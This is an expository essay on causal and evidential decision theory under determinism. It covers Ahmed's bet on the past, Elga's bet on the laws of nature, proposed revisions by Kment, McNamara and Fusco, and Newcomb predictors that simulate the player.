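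Ahmed compares the mistake he sees in CDT to a mistake about tennis. Nadal is about to play Federer on clay, and an oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of their future matches but that Nadal will win all of those on clay. It would be a mistake to bet on Federer because he will win most of the matches overall. CDT ranks Bet 1 higher because it does better across a range of nearby possible worlds, even though Bet 2 is certain to do better in the actual world. The comparison probably won't persuade a committed two-boxer, who already accepts that one-boxers facing a perfect predictor do better in the actual world.

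### The past, the laws and the act

Schwarz identifies the underlying difficulty in *Decision-making under determinism*. Our choices affect neither the distant past nor the laws of nature, so we should hold both fixed when we compare our options. But under determinism, the past and the laws together entail what we choose, even though each is outside our control and our choice is within it. Holding both fixed therefore leaves nothing to vary.

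In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) illustrates the difficulty with a blink. If you had blinked once more than you did while reading the last sentence, it seems that the distant past would still have been the same and the laws would still have been true. It also seems that anything that follows from what would have been true would have been true too. Given determinism, these claims imply that if you had blinked once more, you would not have done so. Dorr keeps the principle about what follows, which means rejecting either the claim about the past or the claim about the laws.

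On Lewis's account, if you had blinked, the laws of nature would have been slightly different. History would have been exactly as it was until just beforehand, when a "small miracle" would have occurred, such as a neuron firing when our laws did not allow it, and the blink would have followed. The event is a miracle only by our laws, not by those of the possible world where it happens.

For Suzie, this means that P has the same truth value whichever bet she considers. Suppose she lowers her hand and collects her dollar. On Lewis's account, if she had raised her hand instead, the world in 10 million BC would have been the same and P would still have been true. A stray neuron would have fired, causing her hand to go up, and she would have won $10. This counterfactual makes Bet 1 look better.

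Dorr gives up the exact past instead. Lewis had worried that any law-abiding world in which you blinked might have a wildly different history, because small differences quickly grow into large ones. Dorr argues from the same fact that a microscopic difference can leave history looking the same for ages and then matter at the last moment. Whenever someone spins a roulette wheel, there is good reason to think that, for each number, some law-abiding world stays extremely close to ours until the spin and has the ball land on that number. Neurons are similarly sensitive to small differences. So if you had blinked, the world would have been different all the way back, but only microscopically until shortly before the blink.

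This sounds as if blinking affects the past. Dorr denies that it does, and points out that Lewis has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because his miracle comes slightly before the act. On either view, if you had acted differently, something earlier would have been different, so both Dorr and Lewis must say that this kind of dependence is not always causation. Other philosophers think of causes as means by which an agent can control things, and on that theory Suzie's hand might cause the ancient state. CDT would then recommend Bet 2. Ahmed rejects that theory of causation because it implies that every human act causes each of the past events that determined it.

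Dorr's main argument for keeping the laws concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. At one debate, nobody put a glass of water on his lectern. If the past would have been exactly the same with a glass there, then the law would have been false, and Frank would have spent his whole career defending a mistake. Hardly anyone will accept that putting a glass of water there would have made this difference.

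In a matching example against Dorr, Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, entail that there is no glass on this lectern during this debate. Dorr has to accept that a glass of water there would have made her career a mistake. He finds this much less strange, because Lavinia chose to stake her career on where people put glasses.

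Suzie's bet closely resembles Lavinia's career. On Dorr's view, if Suzie had raised her hand, the state of the world in 10 million BC would have been slightly different and P would have been false. She would lose a dollar on Bet 1, so a version of CDT that uses Dorr's counterfactuals recommends Bet 2. Dorr therefore counts the case in favour of his view.

Dorr still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Whether a box contains a million dollars is a macroscopic fact, and it can stay the same while the player's neurons fire differently. So Dorr can agree with Drescher about the raised hand but not about the million dollars. He can treat the two cases differently only if the predictor can make a mistake. If the laws guaranteed that the prediction matched the choice, anyone who held the laws fixed and varied the choice would also have to vary the prediction, and with it the contents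 of the box.

Ahmed objects that a theory relying on non-causal dependence does not deserve the name "causal". Dorr cares little about the name. He thinks the theory has enough support from its verdict on Newcomb's problem and from the ordinary thought that a choice depends on what would happen if you made it. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, would rather not choose between Lewis and Dorr, and looks for an account on which neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different.

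EDT does without these counterfactuals, but Schwarz describes a case that is awkward for it too. You have strong evidence for certain deterministic laws and for a claim about the past, which together entail that you will lower your arm. You are asked whether the laws and the claim are both true, and you want to answer correctly. You lower your arm for yes and raise it for no. If you raise your arm, at least one of the two must be false, so answering no is certain to be correct, whereas answering yes is only very likely to be. EDT therefore favours answering no, despite your strong evidence that both are true. Schwarz thinks you should answer yes, but this is less obvious than it looks, since anyone who answers no will have answered correctly.

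### What the slip of paper says

Perhaps everyone in the pub preferred Bet 2 because of how Ahmed describes it. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, Schwarz notes that Ahmed first states P more roughly, as the claim that the past was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. This claim is partly about what Suzie does. If she takes Bet 1, nothing caused her to take Bet 2, and the claim is false. She can therefore control whether it is true by moving her hand, so a follower of CDT can take Bet 2.

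Ahmed's exact version avoids the word "cause" and mentions the actual laws instead. Schwarz thinks that "actual" creates a new ambiguity. His example is a bet on the sentence "everything is just as it actually is". Betting on the sentence wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Betting against it wins $10 if it is false and loses $1 if it is true. The sentence cannot be false, so you should bet on it. Yet if you had bet against it, your bet would have been different from how it actually is, and you would have won $10. CDT therefore seems to imply that you should bet against a logical truth.

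Schwarz explains that the sentence can express either a trivial proposition, which is true whichever world is actual, or one that specifies a single world completely and is false in every other. We think of the trivial proposition when we judge the bet safe, and switch to the other when we ask what would have happened. He suspects a similar switch with P. The reading that makes Bet 2 obviously right may be the one on which Suzie controls whether P is true, and CDT also recommends Bet 2 on that reading.

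Billy also has to find out who has won. If he learns this by watching Suzie's hand, then her winnings depend on her hand and not on anything that happened in 10 million BC. In that case she should lower her hand, and defenders of CDT can agree.

To remove these problems, Billy could replace P with an enormous list of possible arrangements of the world in 10 million BC, without mentioning Suzie, and settle the bet by checking whether the real arrangement was on the list. Schwarz's intuition about such a bet is the opposite of Ahmed's, though it isn't strong. An ancient state that leads to Suzie lowering her hand is in effect a prediction that she will lower it. She would be glad to learn of the prediction, but she can't affect it, so she may as well raise her hand and take the better payoff.

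The new wording weakens the evidence from the pub, since nobody there was thinking about a list of arrangements, but it does not change Suzie's payoffs. As long as she is certain of the laws used to draw up the list, she knows she will lose a dollar if she raises her hand and gain one if she lowers it. Schwarz shows that the case, carefully stated, divides people along much the same lines as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. He finds a related bet on the laws themselves far more troubling for CDT, and *Confession of a causal decision theorist* uses that bet to argue against a wide range of decision theories. Schwarz is also tempted to say that there may be no fact about what someone should do in either case.

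### Outcomes that cannot happen

In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon treats the possibility of predetermined choices as a general challenge for CDT. The challenge arises even in Newcomb's problem, and it affects people who merely suspect that the past has settled what they will do.

Suppose a player thinks there is a 30% chance that the past and the laws of nature have already determined that she will take both boxes. To evaluate taking one box, she needs to know what that act would be worth in that state, but the value is undefined because the state rules out the act. She can't remove this case from the sum by giving it zero probability. On the reasoning behind two-boxing, the state keeps its 30% probability when she considers taking one box, because her act has no effect on which state is actual. The sum therefore includes 0.3 multiplied by an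 undefined value, so it has no total. Chance events elsewhere in the universe don't help, because the problem depends only on whether the past has settled this particular choice.

A defender of CDT has three possible replies, and each has a drawback. She can assume whenever she deliberates that nothing has yet determined her choice, but a convinced determinist would then be basing her choice on something she believes is false.

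She can instead ignore the contradictory combinations and redistribute their probability among the rest. This works well for Suzie, who then compares a loss of $1 with a gain of $1, but it undermines the case for two-boxing. Suppose a player is sure that the past has determined her choice, and her predictor is right 99% of the time. When she evaluates taking one box, she ignores every state that determines her to take two. The probability that the million is there is then 99%, so one box is worth $990,000, while the same method values two boxes at $11,000. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, try to prevent this by ignoring an outcome only when the agent knows that that particular outcome would break a law. Solomon doubts that their theory will always recommend two boxes.

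The remaining option is to count impossible outcomes, as Lewis's account does. The player can then ask what would happen if she took one box after a small miracle, and that outcome has a definite dollar value. But this also puts all four outcomes back into Suzie's table and leads her to Bet 1. Sandgren and Williamson call people who accept such conclusions "die-hard" causalists.

In a 2010 blog post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss draws a more drastic conclusion from a similar problem. He imagines Fred, who cares only about your interests and knows everything except what you will choose and what your choice will cause. Ideally, you would make the choice that Fred would be most pleased to hear about. Pruss takes this to be the basic idea of CDT, in which you estimate how good each option would look to Fred and choose the better one.

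If determinism is true, however, Fred can already work out what you will choose from what he knows of the past and the laws. The other option is incompatible with what he knows, so there is no value for how pleased he would be to hear of it, and you cannot compare the two options. Pruss concludes that someone who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate, and that even taking determinism seriously causes trouble. He grants that people in a deterministic world could still choose rationally if they were wrong about determinism. But if people can choose rationally without being wrong about the basic structure of reality, his argument implies that determinism is false.

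That is a strong conclusion to draw from Fred's case. Drescher's fruit-seeking agent gets what it wants by deliberating, and it would do no worse if it knew that its world was deterministic. It never needs to know how its options would look to someone who had already predicted its move. Also, if Fred knew only the visible outline of the past, as Dorr's account suggests, both options would usually be compatible with what he knew, and he could compare them. This would not help Suzie, because she is betting on the microscopic detail that Fred would lack.

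### Forks and separate roads

Ahmed says that an agent chooses between worlds whose pasts already differ. He thinks it is misleading to picture a decision as a fork in a road, with a single past behind the agent and several futures ahead. Lewis's account fits that picture, apart from the small breach of law at the fork. On Ahmed's account, Suzie is choosing between a world in which P was always true and a world in which it was always false. The worlds open to any agent differ in their pasts as well as their futures, but the differences in their pasts are usually microphysical details that nobody cares about. The bet is unusual because it gives Suzie a reason to care about them.

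Schwarz has a worry that applies to this picture as well as to Dorr's. Suppose you want P to be true for its own sake, and you also enjoy raising your hand. You lower your hand, and P was true, but not because you lowered it, so you have given up a small pleasure and nothing good has come of it. Drescher would answer that you wanted P to be true and it was, whereas if you had raised your hand it would have been false. Schwarz could accept this and still ask what lowering your hand achieved.

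Nobody has scanned Suzie or run a copy of her, so no one else could be making her decision. In Newcomb's problem, the view that the player in the room decides seemed to favour taking two boxes, but it is much less help in choosing a bet here. Lewis, Dorr and Ahmed can all say that Suzie decides, and that she does so now. Lewis and Dorr disagree about whether a law or the distant past would have been different if she had moved her hand the other way, and a follower of CDT needs to know which before choosing a bet. Ahmed thinks Suzie can choose without knowing, because she is already certain which bet wins.

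## A bet on the laws of nature, and causal theories revised for determinism

A stubborn follower of CDT can raise her hand in Suzie's bet, lose a dollar and say, as two-boxers do, that the past was already unfavourable to her. A similar defence is harder to give for a bet on the laws of nature. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Adam Elga, a causal decision theorist, pairs such a bet with a version of Newcomb's problem. He proves that a very wide range of theories, including EDT and the best-known forms of CDT, cannot give the answers a causalist wants in both cases.

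### One theory, two problems

Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are laws of nature without exceptions. Your evidence makes D more likely than not. In the first problem, you raise your hand to affirm D or keep it down to deny D, and you care only about being right. You are certain that nothing you do affects whether D is true or what the world was like long ago.

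For the second problem, let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 was one that, given D, leads to your raising your hand now. Your options and beliefs are the same as before, but you now want H to be true, and you would slightly prefer to keep your hand down. In dollars, the payoffs might be these:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | $1,000,000 | $0 |
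| Keep it down | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with raising your hand in place of taking one box, so by the usual dominance argument a causal theorist will want to keep her hand down. In the first problem she will want to affirm D. She hardly needs a decision theory to see this, because she wants to say something true, thinks D is probably true, and can't change whether it is.

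CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals gets the first problem wrong, as both McNamara and Kment show. There are three cases:

| | If you affirmed D | If you denied D |
|---|---|---|
| D is true and the past leads to your affirming it | Right | Right |
| D is true and the past leads to your denying it | Wrong | Wrong |
| D is false | Wrong | Right |

In the top row you affirm D and are right. If you had denied it instead, a small miracle would have violated D, so your denial would have been right too. In the middle row, a miracle would likewise have made your affirmation wrong. Denying D is therefore never worse than affirming it and is sometimes better, however strong your evidence for D. Dorr's counterfactuals, which keep the laws and let the microscopic past vary, avoid this result. But they also imply that if D is true, H would have been true had you raised your hand, so they favour raising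 it in the second problem.

### Elga's proof

Elga shows that a new theory of counterfactuals would not be enough if the decision theory that uses it is what he calls "suppositional". Such a decision theory values an act by averaging the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each is on the supposition that you do the act. In EDT, you suppose an act by treating it as something you have learned, and in CDT, by considering what would happen if you did it. Elga's proof requires only that, once you suppose an act, the probabilities add up to 1 and all go to possibilities in which you do it.

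D rules out two combinations. If D is true and you raise your hand, the state of the world in 1900 led to your raising it, so H is true. If D is true and you keep your hand down, H is false. The probabilities therefore look like this, with letters for the unknown ones:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

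In the first problem, affirming D is right with probability *a*, and denying it is right with probability *d* + *f*. A theory that recommends affirming D must therefore make *a* > *d* + *f*.

In the second problem, you get the million with probability a + b if you raise your hand, and you get $1,000 for certain plus the million with probability d if you keep it down. The dominance argument for keeping it down does not depend on the size of the prizes. A theory consistent with the argument must therefore recommend keeping your hand down even if the large prize is a billion times the small one, so it cannot make H more probable when you suppose that you raise your hand than when you suppose that you keep it down, which means that a + b is at most d.

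Because probabilities can't be negative, the first requirement implies that a > d and the second implies that a ≤ d, so no suppositional theory can satisfy both.

Elga's second argument shows where the conflict comes from. A causal theorist would like the probabilities of D and H to stay the same whichever act she supposes, because she can influence neither. If she supposes that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is, so H must be at least as probable as D. If she supposes that she keeps it down, D can be true only if H is false, so the negation of H must also be at least as probable as D. If she is 90% confident of D, H and its negation would each need a probability of at least 90%, but the two must sum to 100%. Anyone who thinks D more likely than not must therefore let the probability of D or H vary with the act she supposes, even though she is sure her act influences neither.

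Elga thinks there are viable ways to give up any of the three assumptions (affirming D, keeping the hand down in the second problem, and using a suppositional theory). He says only that their appeal "makes me wish I did not have to choose".

### Crossing out what the laws forbid

Sandgren and Williamson keep Lewis's counterfactuals but argue that some of them are irrelevant to a decision. They imagine Simone, who is 99% confident of a claim about the past. She can accept a bet that wins her a $10,000 car if the claim is true and costs her $10 if it is false. She knows that the claim and the laws of nature together imply that she will not accept. On Lewis's account, she would very probably win the car if she accepted. But she could win it only if the laws were different, and Sandgren and Williamson think it is wishful thinking to bet in that hope.

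Under their rule, for each act, you cross out the states in which you could do it only by breaking a law. You then rescale the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1, and calculate the act's value as in CDT. Accepting the bet is then worth −$10 to Simone and refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses.

In Elga's problems, however, you are confident of D but not certain, so the rule has to specify how sure you must be that an outcome breaks a law before you cross it out. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge, and do not choose among them. If the rule requires certainty, you cross out nothing in either problem and get the same advice that Lewis's version of CDT gives. You take the equivalent of two boxes, but you deny a theory that you believe. If 90% confidence is enough and you have it, then in the second problem you cross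 out the outcomes in which you keep your hand down and H is true, or raise it and H is false. Raising it is then worth $1,000,000 and keeping it down $1,000, so you take the equivalent of one box.

The paper leaves the bet on the laws to future work. Kment describes two additions that Williamson and Sandgren proposed later. One uses impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are exactly as they are but you do what they rule out. On this approach, if you had denied a true D, it would still have been true, and you would have been wrong. Combined with the requirement of certainty, this seems to give both answers a causalist wants, because it assigns some probability to the cells of Elga's table that contain zeros. The drawback is that you have to consider contradictory worlds when deciding whether to raise your hand.

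The other addition is the claim that the bet on the laws is not a genuine decision. This is a little surprising, because Sandgren and Williamson had criticised James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, for saying nearly the same about bets on the past. It is hard to see why a compatibilist should think that caring about a deterministic hypothesis takes a choice away. Joyce's approach also seems to lead to bad choices. Kment imagines that you are very confident of determinism and must bet for or against it. Betting for it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. If you face a real decision only when determinism is false, you should consider only that possibility and bet against determinism to win $1.

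Kment also has a counterexample to the crossing-out rule. Suzie is still certain of determinism, and P is again the proposition on Billy's slip. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that had a 60% chance of landing tails. Suzie wins $1 by raising her hand if P is true or the coin landed heads, and wins $1 by lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. Either act could win or lose without breaking a law, so according to Kment the rule crosses out nothing and gives the same answer as CDT, which is to raise her hand. But she has only a 40% chance of winning if she raises it, because P is then false and she needs heads, and a 60% chance if she lowers it, because P is then true and she needs tails.

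### Averaging EDT and CDT

Kment thinks the trouble with CDT starts with the idea that you should choose the act with the best effects. He imagines that you and Mary each have a button, and the world will improve tomorrow if either of you presses. Once one of you has pressed, the other button does nothing. You can press now, and you are certain that Mary will press later if you don't. Your pressing would cause the improvement, but the world will improve even if you don't press, so you have no reason to press unless you care about the credit.

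Kment concludes that causation matters in another way: it determines which facts a decision leaves unaffected, and an agent should hold those facts fixed when comparing options. They include the laws of nature and, unless causes can work backwards, the whole past. If these facts rule out an option, its value given them is undefined. Pruss argued from a similar difficulty that a determinist cannot consistently deliberate. Kment instead evaluates each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it.

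He shows that this amounts to a weighted average:

Value of an act = w × (its EDT value if the unaffected facts settle whether you do it) + (1 − w) × (its CDT value if they do not)

Here w is the probability that the unaffected facts settle whether you do the act, given that they allow it. EDT is relevant because, if those facts settle the matter, they allow an act only if you will do it, so assuming that they allow it is the same as assuming that you do it.

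A player in Newcomb's problem faces a predictor that is right 99% of the time. She is undecided between one box and two, and thinks the million is equally likely to be there or not. She uses CDT if she is certain that nothing has settled her choice, and EDT if she is certain that the past and the laws have settled it. Kment gives the figures for these two extremes. If she is instead 10% confident that the past and the laws have settled her choice, she might assign 5% to their guaranteeing one box and 5% to their guaranteeing two. When she evaluates one box, she sets aside the 5% in which they rule it out. They guarantee one box in 5 of the remaining 95 percentage points, so w is 5/95, or about 0.053. The same calculation applies to two boxes.

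| Confidence that the past and the laws have settled the choice | w | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 10% | 0.053 | $525,789 | $475,211 |
| 100% | 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The predictor's accuracy and the prizes are the same in every row, so only the player's belief about determinism changes how many boxes she should take. With these figures, an undecided player should take one box if she is more than about 0.2% confident that the past and the laws of nature have settled her choice. She would need to be more confident than that if she were already nearly sure of taking both boxes.

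A critic might object that the theory treats near-determinism very differently from determinism. Suppose the player is certain that the past and the laws give one of her options a 99.99% chance but don't determine her choice. Taking two boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one. If she becomes certain that they do determine it, taking one box is worth $979,000 more. Kment replies that a 99.99% chance of two-boxing still allows one-boxing, so she learns nothing about the million by assuming that one-boxing is allowed. If the past and the laws determine her choice, she can infer from the same assumption that the million is almost certainly there. This explains the jump, but anyone who finds the jump implausible may take it as a reason not to evaluate options on that assumption.

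To apply the average to Elga's problems, suppose that you are 90% confident of D, that you think H is equally likely to be true or false whether or not D is true, and that both acts are open to you if D is false. When you evaluate raising your hand, you set aside the 45% in which D is true and H is false. In the first problem, affirming D is right with probability 45/55, or about 0.82, and denying it with probability 10/55, or about 0.18. In the second, raising your hand is worth about $909,000 and keeping it down about $92,000. So you affirm D but take the equivalent of one box, and give up the dominance argument.

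Under Kment's theory, affirming D is not always the right choice either. In another of his examples, you are 60% confident that D is true and the past leads you to deny it, 10% confident that D is true and the past leads you to affirm it, and 30% confident that D is false. If D is false, you have a one-in-seven chance of affirming it. When you evaluate affirming D, you set aside the 60%, which leaves a 10/40 chance of being right. When you evaluate denying it, you set aside the 10%, which leaves a 30/90 chance. So, on Kment's theory, you should deny D even though you are 70% confident that it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But if many people were in this position, about 70% of those who affirmed D would be right, against 30% of those who denied it. This looks like a serious problem for the theory, since these people care only about being right.

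### Letting the question decide what stays fixed

According to McNamara, the mistake is to assume that counterfactuals hold the same things fixed in every context. For example, whether Caesar would have used nuclear weapons or catapults if he had fought in Korea can depend on whether the conversation is about modern armies or Caesar's own. Elga had briefly suggested that the right way to suppose an act might also differ between decisions, and McNamara develops a theory of this kind.

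McNamara holds fixed the answer to whichever question is salient in a decision, roughly "how do the things I care about depend on what I do?" Your act must not influence which answer is true, each answer must be compatible with every option, and an answer together with an act must determine what you get. In the first of Elga's problems, the question is whether D is true. If you had denied a true D, it would still have been true, so affirming D has a 90% chance of being right and denying it has a 10% chance.

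McNamara works through Ahmed's bet on the past rather than Elga's second problem, but the same reasoning seems to apply. One salient question is whether H is true. Another is whether D is true and, if it isn't, whether H is. Your act and the answer to either question together determine what you get, because if D is true you get $1,000,000 by raising your hand and $1,000 by keeping it down. You can't hold the answers to both questions fixed, since together they may rule out one of your acts. McNamara therefore treats it as indeterminate what would have happened if you had acted differently, and allows every way of ranking possible worlds by similarity. The probability that an act would lead to an outcome then equals the probability of the outcome given the act, so the theory agrees with EDT here and recommends raising your hand.

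In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, McNamara finds only one such question, which is how much money is in the opaque box. Holding the answer fixed favours taking both boxes. A colleague asked why the player could not also hold fixed whether the predictor is accurate, which would favour taking only the opaque box. McNamara replies that the player thinks she can make the prediction wrong, so the predictor's accuracy may not be independent of what she does.

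This reply helps less if the player learns that the predictor calculated her choice from D and the state of the world in 1900, so the prediction can be wrong only if D is false. She cannot influence D, and whether D is true now seems as good a question as it was in Elga's problem. Under McNamara's theory, she should then apparently take one box because of how the predictor works, even if she thinks him no more accurate than before, which a two-boxer will find hard to accept.

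### Laws as predictors

Kment and McNamara both give up the equivalent of two-boxing in Elga's second problem. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries to keep both answers a causalist wants by treating the laws as a predictor. If D is true, D and the state of the world in 1900 amount to a prediction of what you will do. Under H, the prediction is that you raise your hand. As with any reliable predictor, the more confident you become that you will do something, the more confident you should be that it was predicted.

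Fusco illustrates the effect with a predictor who left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to take the free bus there. You are 75% confident that you will stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. But if you get on the bus anyway, you become more confident that she expected you in Secaucus. By the time you arrive, going seems to have been worth nearly $15 and staying almost nothing. If you had stayed, you would have ended up equally sure that staying was better.

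Brian Skyrms developed the standard theory of such shifts, in which you move step by step towards whichever option currently looks better, so you stay in Hoboken. Fusco allows either choice, as long as it looks at least as good as the alternative once you are nearly certain of making it. Fusco's theory can therefore permit two incompatible choices without ranking them. Spohn would object to giving the two options probabilities at all.

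Elga's proof assumes that you evaluate your acts with the same credences in both problems. Fusco accepts that you start with the same credences but argues that they can change as you decide. In the first problem, you may lean towards raising your hand and become more confident of H. In the second, keeping your hand down is worth $1,000 more at every stage, so you lean towards keeping it down and become less confident of H. By the time you act, your credences in the two problems differ, so the proof no longer applies.

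You might also face both problems at once, with a prize for being right about D on top of the Newcomb payoffs. Fusco points out that this is a new problem, and that keeping your hand down dominates only if the prize is less than $1,000. You keep your hand down for a $100 prize, but for $2,000 you can raise it to affirm D and give up the $1,000.

But shifting credences do not seem to resolve the difficulty in the first problem. They change how confident you are of H, but you remain more confident of D than of its negation, so you still cannot hold both D and H fixed. Suppose you hold H fixed, as the case for keeping your hand down in the second problem requires, and let h be its probability when you have finished deliberating. If you affirm D, you can be right only if H is true, so your chance of being right is at most h. If you deny D and H is true, D must be false, so your chance of being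 right is at least h. Denying D is therefore at least as good as affirming it, whatever the value of h.

To affirm D, you would have to hold the laws fixed and let the state of the world in 1900 vary. Fusco deliberately takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different if you had acted otherwise, and argues that in cases like the one in New Jersey you can decide what to do without knowing which. That is plausible when the money depends only on where a predictor expected you to go, but in Elga's first problem you bet on the laws themselves.

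## A predictor that runs a conscious simulation of the player

A predictor who simulates the player goes through her deliberation before she does. That doesn't happen merely because the past and the laws of nature settle what she will do. Suppose the predictor scans her brain in great detail, runs her deliberation on a fast computer, and puts the million in the opaque box only if the simulated player takes that box alone. The simulated player remembers walking into the room, sees two boxes and wonders what to do. If the simulated player is conscious, neither player can tell which one she is.

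The contents of the opaque box may then still depend on her choice, because the copy's choice causes the predictor to fill it or leave it empty. CDT might therefore favour taking one box, even if no influence runs backwards in time.

### Lewis's replica and Aaronson's copy

In an article on the prisoner's dilemma, Lewis (1979) called simulation the predictive process "par excellence". Someone could predict whether he would take his thousand by putting a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and seeing whether it took its thousand. Lewis did not ask how he could know that he wasn't the replica. Neal finds it strange that several writers on Newcomb's problem have mentioned such simulations without asking this.

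Neal had written a paper on the idea in about 1986, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. Neal (2006) set out the idea in a few paragraphs of *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, a paper about what people can infer from their own existence. By then the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had thought of it independently. In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He argued that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

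Aaronson illustrated the point with a player who remembers a childhood camp, a patronising counsellor and some hidden candy bars. She counts the letters in the three names, gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. He reasoned that, since she could base her choice on anything in her memory, a predictor who can reliably foresee it must be able to foresee everything else about her too. He called the task "you-complete", after the problems in computer science whose solution would also solve every other problem in their class.

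Readers of the post doubted this. One pointed out that the predictor only has to forecast a choice of boxes, which may involve a small part of the brain. Another thought that people's minds are too limited to base a choice on just anything. Aaronson replied with the more modest claim that the predictor must recreate the player at least at the moment of choice, along with whatever the choice might be sensitive to. That is enough for his argument, because the player only has to be unsure who she is while thinking about the boxes.

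The claim is harder to defend for players who have made up their minds. One reader imagined that Aaronson's solution had become famous, so a predictor could check whether each player knew and accepted it instead of copying them. But without a copy, the players would lose their reason for taking one box. In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, Aaronson replied that if everyone took one box, predictors would grow lazy, two-boxing would become profitable, and the share of two-boxers would settle at some equilibrium. This is a plausible account of predictors with imperfect information, but it no longer relies on each of them running a copy.

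A predictor doesn't need a copy of the player to be modestly accurate. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, recalls writing a program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It was right about 70% of the time, using only crude patterns in the earlier presses. Neal therefore limits the claim to predictors who are almost never wrong about anybody, with an accuracy such as 99.99%. Some players' choices will depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks during a calculation. He sees no way to predict such choices except by simulating both the player's thoughts and the room around her.

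### Whether anyone could make the copy

If physics were classical, a predictor could in principle measure every molecule in the player's body without disturbing her and calculate what she would do. Quantum mechanics does not allow this. By the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can turn one system in an arbitrary, unknown quantum state into two systems in that state.

The proof starts with the two numbers, α and β, that determine how likely a measurement of a quantum bit is to give 0 or 1. Two identical quantum bits would need the numbers α², αβ, αβ and β² for their four possible results. Quantum processes only change these numbers linearly, so none can turn α and β into their squares and products. Measuring the original doesn't help either, because a measurement gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

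Randomness in the brain would not be an obstacle by itself. As Aaronson noted in a comment on his blog post, a predictor who knew only that a player would take one box with probability p could put in the million with probability p. Her average winnings would then be 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when she is certain to take one box. But the predictor may be unable to learn p without damaging her brain.

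A scanner could measure the coarser features of a brain without much disturbance, and that may be enough to copy the player if thinking depends only on those features. Nobody knows whether it does. Neal suspects that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being very like the player, but that for some players this being would quite often choose differently. Aaronson regards the question as open. The puzzles about copied minds trouble him enough that he would like a physical obstacle to copying to exist, but he warns that they are not evidence of one.

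### The four possible states

Neal (2026) works out what a player should do if the predictor can make a good but imperfect copy of her. While she deliberates, she may be the real player or the copy, and the other may take one box or two. The amounts below are the real player's winnings, which Neal assumes both of them care about.

| | You are the player; the copy takes one box | You are the player; the copy takes two | You are the copy; the player takes one box | You are the copy; the player takes two |
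|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Neither act is better in every column, so the dominance argument no longer applies. Neal assumes that the player thinks she is equally likely to be either one, and that her choice tells her nothing about which she is. R is again the accuracy of the predictor, which here is also the probability that the other one chooses as she does. EDT then gives:

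V(one box) = (R/2) × 1,000,000 + ((1 − R)/2) × 0 + (R/2) × 1,000,000 + ((1 − R)/2) × 1,001,000

V(two boxes) = ((1 − R)/2) × 1,001,000 + (R/2) × 1,000 + ((1 − R)/2) × 0 + (R/2) × 1,000

V(one box) − V(two boxes) = 999,000 × R

At 99% accuracy, taking one box is worth $989,010 more than taking both. EDT favours taking one box at any accuracy above zero, whereas in the ordinary problem it does so only above 50.05%.

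CDT needs only the bottom row of the table. Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is the player and gains $1,000,000 if she is the copy, whatever the other one does:

U(one box) − U(two boxes) = ½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500

So CDT also favours taking one box, provided the copy is accurate enough to leave her unsure whether she is the player or the copy. Accuracy beyond that makes no difference.

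When the predictor is almost perfect, EDT's figure is nearly twice CDT's. Neal explains that CDT measures the effect of a single choice, while two individuals, the player and her simulation, are each making one. If both take one box, the total gain is twice $499,500, or $999,000. EDT includes the other's choice because the player's own choice is evidence about it. At an accuracy of 0.5, her choice is no evidence about the other's, and EDT's figure falls to $499,500, the same as CDT's.

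### How likely it has to be that she is the copy

The player does not need to think that the odds are even. Let c be her probability of being the copy. CDT favours taking one box if

c × 1,000,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

which simplifies to c > 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. As with EDT's cutoff in the ordinary problem, this depends on the ratio of the prizes. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, she would have to think that she had more than one chance in 11 of being the copy.

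Because the cutoff is low, the argument holds even for someone with considerable doubts about Neal's assumptions, so anyone who takes simulation seriously will find it hard to reject. One of these assumptions is functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A functionalist will accept that a detailed simulation of a thinking person is conscious. Others may say that it would be a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. The player knows that she is conscious, so if simulations are zombies, she knows that she is not a simulation. Neal would then treat the simulation like any other evidence the predictor had used, and take both boxes.

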